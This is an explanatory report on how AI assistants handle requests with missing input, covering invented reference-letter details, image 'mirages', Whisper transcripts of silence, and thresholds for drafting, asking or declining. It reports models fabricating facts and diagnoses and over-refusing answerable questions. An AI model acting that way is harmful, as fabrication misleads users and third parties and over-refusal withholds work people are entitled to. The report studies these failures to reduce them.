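# When AI Systems Should Decline to Generate Output from Insufficient Input, and How to Explain Refusals

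## What counts as too little input, and what an assistant can do about it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing word by word. People use them to draft letters, summarise documents and fill in forms, but often leave out the material these tasks need. They type one line and expect a page, mention a file they forgot to attach, or paste notes that cover half of what they want to know. A language model can still produce fluent text in all these cases, because it can write about a fact without having the relevant information. The alternative is abstention, which means withholding all or part of the requested output because the basis for it is missing.

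Suppose a user asks an assistant to "Write a reference letter for Maria" and supplies nothing else. The assistant does not know whether Maria was the user's employee, student or tenant, how long the user has known her, or whether the letter is for a job, a degree course or a flat. It also does not know what Maria has achieved, which is mostly what a reference letter describes.

In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for reference letters but gave it little more than a name, gender, age and occupation. ChatGPT wrote the letters anyway and invented the details. It praised Kelly, a 22-year-old student at UCLA, for "exceptional academic performance" and a gift for teamwork, and credited Joseph, of the same age and university, with volunteer projects and engineering clubs. The inventions also leaned towards stereotype. Across 120 letters,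 words for leadership and for taking charge had somewhat higher odds of appearing in the men's letters (odds ratios of 1.07 and 1.18), and words for warmth and cooperation in the women's (0.91). Those gaps are small, the researchers called this part of their work preliminary, and the ChatGPT of 2023 is long out of date. But any model given no facts about a person can only draw on what letters about such people usually contain.

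An invented achievement matters because a real person will sign the letter and somebody else will act on it. According to the UK government's guidance page *References*, a work reference must be fair and accurate, and the employer must be able to back it up. A worker who loses a job offer over a misleading reference may be able to claim damages. Maria is unlikely to sue over an invented award, but false praise can harm other people. In the California Supreme Court case *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School Dist* (1997), school officials had allegedly praised a former administrator without reservation while knowing of sexual misconduct complaints against him. Another district hired him, and he allegedly molested a student. The court held that such letters can lead to liability if they create a foreseeable and substantial risk of physical harm to a third person. The ruling is narrow, and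 it concerned concealment more than invention. Still, one rule the court used, from a standard summary of American tort law, also covers a speaker who knows "that he has not the knowledge which he professes", which comes close to describing a manager who reads and signs praise that a program made up.

Using an assistant for the prose is still reasonable. The Association of American Medical Colleges reports in *AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter* that medical faculty already do so for residency applications. One physician in the article used to draft her letters as rough bullet points, and notes like hers already contain the facts and need only polishing.

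### Five kinds of insufficient input

Input is insufficient when the text, files and context of a request lack what a correct output would need. The plainest kind is the bare request for Maria's letter, which comes with no material. A second kind is a missing file, as when the user writes "summarise the attached report" but no report arrived.

Sometimes the user supplies everything needed except one fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Other requests have several readings. In the title question of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), "the championship" could mean the second tier of English football or a different competition, and "richest" could refer to income or to the owner's fortune. The material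 may also cover only part of the question. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro et al., 2025) describes a question about the average income of a city where the documents contain only two people's salaries.

Muhamed and colleagues also count contradictions and false premises as flawed inputs. These differ from insufficient input because the material is present but wrong.

The dog owner and the football fan leave out different things. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a request ambiguous if it leaves open which problem the user means, and underspecified if it states the problem clearly but omits something needed to solve it. The paper argues that ambiguity is easier to notice because the competing readings are there in the words, whereas a model can silently fill in a missing fact with a typical value, such as 20 kg for the dog's weight. This seems right for the dog but less so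 for Maria, because "reference letter" could mean one for a landlord or one for an employer, and a model can easily write the employer's version without noticing the other reading. *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing information from long tasks, also distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification, while *Who is the richest club in the championship?* uses "underspecified" for both. The wider sense suits an assistant better because either gap can lead to the wrong output, so an underspecified request here means one that leaves out a detail on which the right output depends.

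The last clause of that definition matters because most requests leave something out, and many omissions do no harm. *LHAW* tests whether an omission matters by removing a detail from a task and giving the rest to AI agents, which are models that work through a task in steps using tools. If the agents consistently fail, the gap is "outcome-critical"; other gaps turn out to be benign.

Some gaps in the input are hard to notice even after the task is done. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared agents' performance on fully specified tasks and on tasks where the goal, the context or a constraint was unclear or missing. An unclear or missing goal lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, while unclear or missing context mostly led to wasted effort. When a constraint was missing, agents finished slightly more often than on the fully specified task, but every finished run broke the constraint.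 A user who saw only that the task was finished would have no reason to check for the violation.

### Missing facts and missing preferences

Maria's job title is a fact, and an assistant can't work it out by good judgement. The tone of her letter is a preference, and so, usually, is its length. An assistant may often choose these itself, because the user can see the choice on the page and change it, whereas a wrong fact may go out over the user's signature. If the university accepts only one page, however, the length of the letter is a fact about the university rather than a preference.

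Users do care about the preferences they leave out. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, logged two weeks of questions that three junior researchers put to a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a long report. They compared the first wording of each question with the last. In 176 cases the researcher had added something on the way:

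- 45% of these first questions lacked scope, such as a period or a population;
- 37% lacked a precise technical term;
- 33% lacked a preference about criteria or format.

Three people is a small sample, but the follow-up experiment supports the same conclusion. When the team removed such details from benchmark questions, the agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, but their reports answered a slightly different question and so met the original need less well.

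An assistant has less freedom to choose when it acts instead of writing. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). How tidy a desktop should be is a matter of taste, but this wrong guess may be impossible to undo. The Model Spec advises working out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking where appropriate.

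The length of a prompt is a poor guide to whether it gives enough input. "Write a poem about anything" is shorter than the request for Maria's letter, but it is sufficient because the user has left every choice open and the poem makes no factual claims that could be false. A poem for Maria's retirement party that mentions her career would require facts about that career.

### Three reasons for not answering

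An assistant may not produce what the user wants because the input is missing information, the model lacks the knowledge, or its rules disallow the request. Researchers long studied these reasons separately. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, combines them in one framework that considers the query, the model's knowledge, and human values. The query "What causes the symptoms?" is incomplete because it doesn't name the symptoms. A model may lack the knowledge to answer a question about Christoph Schlingensief's occupation because its training data included little about him. Requests for help with abuse conflict with human values.

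The survey expresses the scheme as a function. For a request x and a candidate output y, a(x) is the degree to which the request is answerable, c(x, y) is the model's confidence in the output, and h(x, y) is the fit with human values, each between 0 and 1. The degree of abstention r(x, y) is then

- 1 (abstain fully) if any of the three scores is 0;
- 0 (return the output) if all three are 1;
- M(a, c, h) otherwise, where M is a rule that the system's designer chooses, and which can yield a partial answer.

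Maria's letter shows why a and c need to be separate. A model may have good reason to be confident that its text is a good reference letter, even when the request contains none of the facts needed to make the letter true.

Brahman and colleagues' CoCoNot taxonomy, from the same year, extended the study of noncompliance beyond unsafe requests to "incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate, and humanizing requests", as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. Its test set has about a thousand prompts, most of them written by language models.

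In practice, the three reasons for declining differ in whether and how the user can fix the problem. A user can usually supply missing input in one reply, such as "She was my lab technician for three years, and the letter is for nursing school." If the model lacks the knowledge, rewording the question won't help, though the user can sometimes paste in a source. If the request is disallowed, more detail about Maria won't make it acceptable.

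The survey's query perspective covers more than missing input in this sense, since it also includes questions that nobody can answer, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. Kirichenko and colleagues separate the two by asking whether the question would become answerable if the user gave more details. Even if it would, the user may not have those details. *PassiveQA* (2026), a question-answering system, allows for this by distinguishing two cases when it abstains: the topic is absent from its knowledge base, or the topic is present but lacks information that the user's clarification could not recover.

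Users can easily confuse the reasons for a refusal, because "I can't help with that" fits all of them. Some evidence suggests that the reasons also overlap inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 213 sets of closely matched prompts to compare a model's internal activity when it refused with its activity when it answered. In six models, the shift towards refusing for lack of knowledge pointed in much the same direction as the shift towards refusing for safety (a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the strongest layer, where 1 means the same direction). Signals specific to each reason emerged mainly in later layers. The knowledge prompts asked about things that do not exist or that lack support, so the result does not show how a model responds when a user forgets an attachment.

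### Five possible responses

Faced with the bare request for Maria's letter, an assistant can do one of five things.

| Response | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Draft with silent guesses | "Maria worked in my team for four years and won our 2024 service award." |
| Draft with stated assumptions | A letter under the note "I have assumed that you were Maria's manager and that this is for a job application." |
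| Draft with placeholders | "I have known Maria for [number of years] as her [your role]. She impressed me most when she [achievement]." |
| Ask | "How do you know Maria, what is the letter for, and what has she done well?" |
| Decline | "I can't write this letter yet, because I have no information about Maria." |

A draft that silently fills gaps in the input is fabrication, because it presents as fact something that the input does not contain and the model does not know. A stated assumption is also a guess, but the user can see it and correct it. Among the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Stating assumptions suits some gaps better than others. "I have assumed this is for a job" is reasonable, but "I have assumed that Maria won an award" is absurd, because a disclaimer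 does not make it acceptable to invent an award.

A placeholder is a visible marker where the user must supply a fact. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) used one in a prompt for rewriting unclear questions. The prompt instructed the model to insert "[SPECIFY: missing detail]" instead of guessing when it could not infer a critical detail with high confidence. A clarifying question asks the user for the detail directly. A refusal tells the user that the assistant will not produce the output, or will not produce it yet.

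An assistant can combine these responses, for instance by writing a draft with placeholders and ending with one question. A draft with placeholders is a partial abstention, while asking or declining withholds the whole letter for the time being. Studies define abstention differently. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as abstention even if it only communicates uncertainty or caveats, so some drafts with stated assumptions would qualify. The best response depends on how much trouble a wrong guess would cause compared with a question.

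An assistant can err in both directions. Under-abstention means producing the output when the input was not enough, as with the service award, and language models often do this. Over-abstention means declining or asking when the input was enough, such as asking for Maria's middle name after the user has pasted two pages of notes on her. A low rate of one error can hide a high rate of the other. In one of Muhamed and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it could have answered. It identified the right kind of flaw only 54.1% of the time.

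## Checking whether the input has arrived and is enough

An assistant can respond sensibly to a gap in the input only if the model, or the software around it, detects the gap. A missing file should be the easiest gap to detect, since any program can count attachments. But a model that receives the words "the attached report" without a report often carries on as if it had one.

### Images that never arrived

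The most detailed evidence concerns images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Stanford, introduces Phantom-0, a test of 200 questions about pictures, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The questions cover 20 categories, from radiology and microscope slides to birds, number plates and circuit diagrams. The researchers sent each question without a picture or further instructions, but added "Answer based on the image" if the question also made sense without one. GPT-5 then judged the replies, counting a reply as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor showed any uncertainty.

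The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Many of the mirages were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 identified a missing slide as kidney tissue, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the same slide as heart muscle.

People who evaluate these models often tell them to base their statements on the visual evidence in the data, because this improves accuracy when there is an image. When there was no image, the same instruction raised most models' mirage rate to 90 to 100%.

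The invented findings also leaned towards serious illness. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a skin mole, an ECG, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each, with no image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent single outcomes, but diseases, including melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment, were more common in total. The test covered only one model, and the prompt falsely stated that the message had one attachment, so the result is a poor guide to how often chatbots in general would invent findings. The test is a fair imitation of an app whose upload fails after the app has told the model that a file is attached.

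Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions from three image benchmarks without the images. In one version, the questions referred to the images as usual. In the other, an added line said the image was missing and told the model to take its best guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. The researchers infer that explicit guessing makes a model more conservative, whereas a model left to assume there is an image also exploits hidden patterns in the questions.

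That comparison counted right answers rather than mirages, so it doesn't prove that admitting an image is missing stops a model from inventing one. It does suggest that right answers are weak evidence that an image arrived. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy without images, so a developer who watched only accuracy could easily overlook a broken upload.

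The newest models Asadi and colleagues tested were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which other models have since overtaken. Their successors may do better, but in the study newer versions of a model sometimes had higher mirage rates than older ones. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models. Replies from one of them, GLM-4.6-flash, so rarely mentioned that the image was missing that three of the four benchmarks produced too few such replies to study. The paper suggests that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from the wording of the question alone, or it may form an internal representation of a picture that doesn't exist. Removing giveaway wording from the data would help only with the first. The paper leaves the causal test of this hypothesis to later work.

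Mirages were less frequent in the companies' own chat apps than through the API, the interface that developers use, and Asadi and colleagues suspect that the apps have extra safeguards. Anthropic has published one rule of this kind. Its Spanish-language page *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) reproduces the English system prompt, the standing instructions for each conversation in the Claude apps. In the prompt, Anthropic warns that a message can imply an image when the user forgot to upload it, and adds, "Claude has to check for itself." Both the November 2025 and the January 2026 versions contain the rule. Asadi and colleagues did not test it separately, but a rule like this may be fragile, since the chat apps produced mirages about as often as the API did when the researchers put "Number of attachments: 1" in front of the question.

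### Recordings without speech

Speech recognisers have the same trouble with silence. Whisper, an open recogniser from OpenAI, writes a transcript one piece at a time, much as a chatbot writes a reply, and when the audio contains little information it tends to produce a likely sentence. This may be partly because of its training data. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio that nobody curated by hand, so some silence, noise and music may have been paired with unrelated text, according to *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026).

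*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these fabrications, 38% were harmful, for instance because they perpetuated violence or implied false authority. Fabrications were more common for speakers with longer pauses, a symptom of aphasia.

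The rate is much higher when a recording has no speech at all. Whisper's large-v3 version wrote something for 40.3% of the recordings examined in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański and colleagues, 2025), according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Zolkepli found that the same version wrote words on 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other non-speech sounds and 97.0% of 600 clips of music. Differences in the audio, the settings and what counts as output probably explain some of the gap. Large-v3 failed on all of Zolkepli's clips if a lone full stop counts as output.

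More recent recognisers do better but still fail often. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested Qwen3-ASR, Funasr-ASR and Seed-ASR on noise recordings for which the correct transcript was empty. The three recognisers produced text for 25 to 29% of the files.

Whisper's usual defence is a no-speech threshold. For each segment, the model estimates the probability that nobody is speaking. The software drops the segment if two conditions hold:

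- the no-speech probability is above one threshold;
- the average log-probability of the transcript, which measures how predictable the model found its own words, is below another.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.6 and −1. Over a silent stretch, the model puts the chance of no speech at 0.9 and writes "Thank you for watching", with a probability of 0.8 for each word. The first condition holds, but the average log-probability is ln 0.8, or about −0.22. This is well above −1, so the invented sentence stays in the transcript. The second condition can keep quiet speech that the model transcribed with high probability, but it lets stock phrases through for the same reason. Some installations have no such filter. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program for running models in production, offers neither threshold.

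Training a speech recogniser to stay silent when there is no speech can also make it miss real speech, a form of over-abstention. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose training included recordings without speech. It wrote words on only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it also recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, against 69.8% for large-v3. To remedy this, Zolkepli trained large-v3 to output nothing for recordings without speech and to transcribe synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper often invents. The best resulting version wrote words on 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words on 47.8% of real voice-free recordings, most of them chosen because a model had already failed on them. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports cutting invented text on non-speech audio by more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech.

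### Checks before the model runs

Ordinary software can catch many of these cases before a model invents anything. The checks below take almost no compute, but none catches every case.

| Check | Warning sign | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of files | The message mentions an attachment, but the count is zero | The user attached the wrong file |
| Extracted text | A 30-page PDF yields no text | The pages are scans, which a person could read |
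| Detected speech | A voice detector finds no speech in the recording | The speaker is very quiet |
| Transcript length | An hour of speech yields nine words, or ten seconds yield 400 | An invented sentence has a normal length |

The app has to count the files it actually received. If it writes "Number of attachments: 1" from a template, whether or not the upload worked, it recreates the prompt that raised the mirage rates. If the count is zero, the app can tell the user before it calls the model, or tell the model that no image is attached.

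For audio, the developer should run a separate voice detector first, because once Whisper has written a fluent sentence, the text alone may not show that the recording had no speech. Barański and colleagues compiled a list of Whisper's most common invented phrases so that software could delete them. Such a list works best on recordings already known to contain no speech, because people do sometimes say phrases like "thank you for watching". Zolkepli found that 53.6% of large-v3's output on voice-free recordings exactly matched a phrase on a longer list of this kind, but so did roughly a fifth of its output on speech clips from the same source. The length check catches a different fault, in which the recogniser repeats one word hundreds of times.

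When an image matters enough to justify a second run, a system can also answer the question both with and without it. If the two answers hardly differ, the image probably had little influence on the first. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study of heart images in which a controlling program made such comparisons. It cut the whole system's mirage rate to zero without reducing diagnostic accuracy, although the individual models inside it still produced mirages.

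### A checklist of required facts

None of these checks would stop the request "Write a reference letter for Maria", because the message arrived intact and refers to no file. It lacks the information needed for the letter, and the assistant can detect that only if it has some idea of what a reference letter must contain.

The most direct method is a checklist of required facts. The table shows one applied to the request alone, and again after the user adds, "She was my lab technician for three years, and the letter is for nursing school."

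| Required fact | Bare request | After the user's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Who the letter is about | First name only | First name only |
| Who is writing | Missing | Name and position missing |
| How the writer knows Maria | Missing | She was the writer's lab technician |
| For how long | Missing | Three years |
| What the letter is for | Missing | Admission to nursing school |
| What Maria did well, with an example | Missing | Missing |

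The reply supplies three facts. Two of the remaining gaps, Maria's surname and the writer's details, are minor because they are easy to add at the end and the rest of the letter doesn't depend on them. The last row matters most because the letter is about Maria's achievements. The table omits tone and length because they are preferences.

A checklist can only catch missing facts that are on it. A landlord wants to know whether Maria paid her rent, but the list above doesn't include that. The letter's purpose therefore has to be the first item, since it determines which other facts the letter needs. For research requests, scope would be near the top, because users leave it out most often. When nobody knows which facts belong on a list, a developer can find out with the removal test from *LHAW*.

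A filled row can also be useless. "She was great" answers the question about Maria's achievements but names none that the letter could include. And if a language model fills in the checklist, it can invent entries just as it can invent lines of the letter. One safeguard is to make the model quote the user's words that support each entry, then use ordinary code to check that the quotes appear in the input. This catches an invented award but not an entry based on a misreading of a real sentence. A checklist also can't reveal what the user chooses to leave out, such as the complaints that the school officials in *Randi W.* allegedly knew about.

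### Rating whether the material is enough

Most requests have no ready-made checklist, but a developer can ask a model to rate whether the material is enough for the task. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach for systems that fetch documents and then answer a question from them. It defines the fetched text, or context, as sufficient if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in that text.

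The rater judges only whether the text provides an answer, and doesn't need to know the right one. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient. Under this definition, a document that gives a wrong answer can also be sufficient, because the rater doesn't judge whether the information is true.

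The team hand-labelled 115 deliberately difficult examples, including some with text that named the right person but didn't answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the labels 87% of the time, and 93% when its prompt included one worked example. The published rates imply that, with the example, it passed 4 of the 53 insufficient contexts and rejected 4 of the 62 sufficient ones. A current model would probably rate more accurately, but the method has a problem that a better rater would not fix.

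Leading models of the time answered correctly in 35–62% of the cases that the rater marked insufficient. Sometimes they guessed right on a yes-or-no question or chose the intended reading of an ambiguous one. Often they had learned the answer in training. A system that refused whenever the rating was "insufficient" would withhold all these correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the rating with the model's confidence in its answer to predict which answers were likely to be wrong. Among the answers given, this raised the share that were correct by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, although on one dataset the rating brought no improvement for Gemma.

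The objection is much weaker for Maria's letter. No model learned from its training data how a particular lab technician behaved at work, so a guess about her is unlikely to be right in any detail that matters. An "insufficient" rating is a better reason to decline when the missing facts are private than when they are public.

Partial material can make a model less cautious than no material at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without any documents, but only 52% of the same questions with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is welcome, because the documents often contained the answer. But in many cases where they didn't, the models answered wrongly, and the researchers suspect that simply having context made them more confident. Half a page of notes on Maria could also make a model too confident.

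The definition also needs some adapting for writing tasks, because Joren and colleagues tested only questions with a definite answer, and a request for a letter has no single correct response. The rater can go through the checklist one row at a time, checking whether the text answers a question such as "How long has the writer known Maria?", rather than judging whether the whole request is sufficient for a letter. The method was designed for questions like these.

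### Sampling answers under different readings

A different approach is to let the model answer several times and see what varies. This suits requests with more than one reading. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The researchers call the full set of correct answers the question's world ambiguity. Its model ambiguity is the subset that a particular model knows. Their method, CircleClar, estimates that subset in four steps:

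1. Ask the model several times for all plausible answers, and pool the results.
2. For each candidate answer, have the model rewrite the question so that only that answer fits, for example by naming the 1967 film.
3. Give the rewritten question back to the model several times.
4. Keep the candidate if it is the most frequent answer and comes back often enough to clear a threshold.

The model should abstain if no answers survive, answer if one does, and ask which one the user meant if two or more do. CircleClar was better overall at choosing among these three responses than simply instructing the model to choose. On 1,000 ambiguous questions, its set of answers for GPT-5.5 exactly matched the reference set only 19.9% of the time, compared with 16.8% when GPT-5.5 listed all plausible answers in one go. The low score is partly due to gaps in the reference answers.

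The method misses any reading that the model doesn't propose in the first step, and it keeps a false answer if the model makes the same mistake consistently. A more basic problem, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge, is that their measure of model ambiguity leaves out readings that a model can recognise but cannot answer. A model that knows only the 2016 film has one surviving answer, so by the rule it should reply "Scarlett Johansson". They argue that such a model has no alternative on which it can act. But the user may have meant the older film, and a person who had seen only the remake could still ask "Which version?"

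The request for Maria's letter is almost entirely of this kind. The assistant can see that the letter might be for a landlord, an employer or a nursing school, but it doesn't know the relevant facts for any of them. If it applied the rule strictly, it would abstain, but asking a question would serve the user better.

A looser version of sampling still helps. If an assistant drafts the letter ten times and Maria is a nurse in one draft and an accountant in another, the input clearly did not specify her job. But agreement between drafts doesn't show that a detail came from the user. Ten drafts could all praise Maria's warmth because of the stereotypes that Wan and colleagues found.

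### Why confidence is a poor guide

Checking the model's confidence in its answer would be simpler, but a confident answer can still include details the user never supplied. Developers often measure confidence by the average log-probability of the words, as Whisper's filter does. This average reflects how predictable the words were, given the request and the words before each one. "Maria is a dedicated and reliable member of our team" is highly predictable in a reference letter, so it could score well even if the user never mentioned a team.

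Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested how far confidence can reveal that a question has no good answer. He gave five open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, up to 300 questions each from a benchmark called SelfAware. Half had a factual answer and half had no definite one. This produced three groups: questions that the model answered correctly, questions that it answered wrongly, and unanswerable questions. Wagner then compared two scores. One was the model's confidence. The other came from a probe, a simple classifier that he trained on the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. The averages for Gemma 2 2B, on a standardised scale, show the pattern:

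| Question | Answer confidence | Answerability score from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates correct answers from the other two groups, but it hardly distinguishes questions the model got wrong from unanswerable ones. The probe separates unanswerable questions from all the answerable ones, including those the model got wrong. Wagner compares the two methods by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random pair of answerable and unanswerable questions in the right order, which is 0.5 by chance. Across the five models, confidence scored 0.54 to 0.67 and the probes scored 0.97 to 0.99.

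The probes' scores were near-perfect largely because SelfAware's unanswerable questions are often philosophical and use different words from the factual ones. A bag-of-words classifier, which looks only at which words occur and has no access to the model, reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. Wording was much less predictive there, and the bag-of-words classifier scored 0.59. The trained probes fell to 0.69–0.73, while confidence scored 0.50–0.58, close to chance. The models answered questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones.

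Asking the model "can you correctly answer this?" worked well on SelfAware for Gemma (0.88) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.81), but poorly for the three Qwen models (0.61–0.66). On CREPE it worked poorly for all five. Prompting Llama to point out false assumptions didn't help it discriminate either. It objected to 74% of the false premises, but also to 57% of the sound questions. When Wagner used the probe to decide which questions should get that prompt, Llama objected to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions.

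Wagner concludes that a system should answer only if its confidence and answerability scores each meet a separate threshold. In his test on Llama, this rule kept 12 of 16 correct answers, compared with 5 for confidence alone under the same limits on errors. Sixteen answers is a very small sample, and all five models are small by current standards, so the gap could be narrower in a leading model. Neither benchmark consists of requests with missing material. But the underlying argument still applies to Maria's letter, because the probability of a sentence depends on how such letters usually read, not on whether the sentence is true of her.

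### Reading the model's internal state

The probes might make it possible to build an automatic detector that reads the model's internal activity and stops it whenever the input is insufficient. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tried to build one in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, using datasets closer to the subject of this report, including maths problems that lacked a necessary quantity and passages that lacked the answer to a question.

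For single questions, a probe trained on one maths dataset also detected gaps in the other, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 across six open models. Between the two passage datasets, the range was 0.77 to 0.90. The probes beat a bag-of-words classifier by a wide margin on both kinds of material, so they had learned more than which words signal a gap. When a probe was trained on maths and tested on passages, or the reverse, its performance depended heavily on the model and on the layer it read.

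In real conversations, though, the missing facts often arrive one message at a time. The team built 423 conversations in which a simulated user reveals the details of a maths, programming or writing task step by step. Each conversation has several points where the assistant could reply, and each of these 1,661 points has a label showing whether the user has supplied enough information yet.

The single-question probes failed here. In three of four models, the layers where they normally worked best scored 0.20 to 0.55, no better than chance and sometimes worse. In 74–98% of the conversations, the probes classified the input as sufficient one or two messages too early. An assistant that relied on them would have started writing while the user was still explaining.

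Probes trained on the conversations did far better, at about 0.93, but a bag-of-words classifier that used only the user's messages reached 0.91. Both scores are high partly because later messages are more likely to complete the task. Among replies at the same point in a conversation, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81 and the bag of words scored 0.79. A developer would gain little from the probe, which also requires access to the model's internals. Users of closed models such as Claude and GPT don't have that access, but they can still classify the words of a message.

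Kamiński and colleagues also tested whether detection improved the final result. Whenever the probe signalled a gap, the model had to ask a question, and the simulated user answered it. Between 74 and 88% of these interruptions came when something was missing, compared with 54 to 58% of interruptions at random moments. Yet the share of tasks completed correctly rose significantly in only two of the four models, and in Qwen3.5-9B it fell from 76.4% to 69.3%. Qwen's share rose to 83.7% when the final answer was simply preceded by a restatement of everything the user had said.

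Better detection would not have closed that gap. When the researchers replaced the probe with the true labels, so that Qwen asked a question exactly when something was missing, it completed 72.1% of the tasks, fewer than without interruptions. They attribute most of the remaining shortfall to how models use the answer to a question. A model can also detect that information is missing and answer anyway.

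## Deciding whether to draft, ask or decline

Once an assistant has detected a gap in its input, it can write the draft anyway, ask the user, or decline. A wrong draft takes time to repair, and does more damage if nobody notices the mistake. A question takes time to read and answer, and declining leaves the user with the work. Comparing these drawbacks gives a threshold for how likely a draft must be to be right before the assistant should write it.

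### A threshold from two costs

The simplest version needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that a draft written now is right;
- q is the chance that the draft is right if the assistant asks first and the user answers;
- L is the cost of a wrong draft;
- c is the cost of asking.

A draft written now is wrong with probability 1 − p, so drafting costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking always costs c, and the draft that follows is still wrong with probability 1 − q, which adds (1 − q)L. Drafting now is at least as good as asking when (1 − p)L ≤ c + (1 − q)L, which simplifies to

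p ≥ q − c/L.

Suppose asking takes one minute of the user's time and a draft written after the user answers is right 95% of the time. The threshold then depends only on L, which the table gives in minutes.

| What goes wrong with Maria's letter | L | Threshold for p | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tone is too stiff, and the user asks for a warmer version | 1 | −0.05 | Always draft |
| The letter is for a landlord instead of a nursing school, and the user has to explain this and check a new one | 10 | 0.85 | Ask if p is below 0.85 |
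| The letter reaches the school with an invented award, and the user has to withdraw it | 100 | 0.94 | Ask if p is below 0.94 |

When L is 1, answering a question takes as long as fixing the draft, so asking isn't justified however likely an error is. When L is 100, the assistant should draft straight away only if asking would barely improve its chance of being right.

By the same inequality, a question is worth asking only if the answer would raise the chance of a right draft by more than c/L, which is ten percentage points when L is 10 and one point when L is 100. So an assistant can be very unsure and still have no reason to ask. If the user doesn't know what the nursing school wants from a referee either, the question wastes a minute whatever the stakes. An answer can even make a draft worse if the model handles it badly, as Qwen3.5-9B did in the experiment by Kamiński and colleagues.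 For that model q was on average lower than p, so no value of L would have justified the questions.

For the bare request "Write a reference letter for Maria", p is close to zero because nobody can reliably guess Maria's achievements. Even with an independent 80% chance of guessing each of five missing facts correctly, the assistant would get all five right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With p at zero, asking takes less time on average than drafting if a wrong letter would waste more than c/q, or about 63 seconds.

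### When nobody can reply

Suppose a hospital's personnel office runs a program overnight to draft 300 reference letters from forms, and some managers have left half the form empty. Nobody is there to answer a question, so the program can only draft or decline. If declining costs d, drafting is at least as good when (1 − p)L ≤ d, which gives

p ≥ 1 − d/L.

If a clerk spends two minutes on each letter the program declines to write, and a wrong letter takes up ten, the program should draft only when p, the probability that the letter would be right, is at least 0.8. If a wrong letter takes up a hundred minutes, the threshold rises to 0.98.

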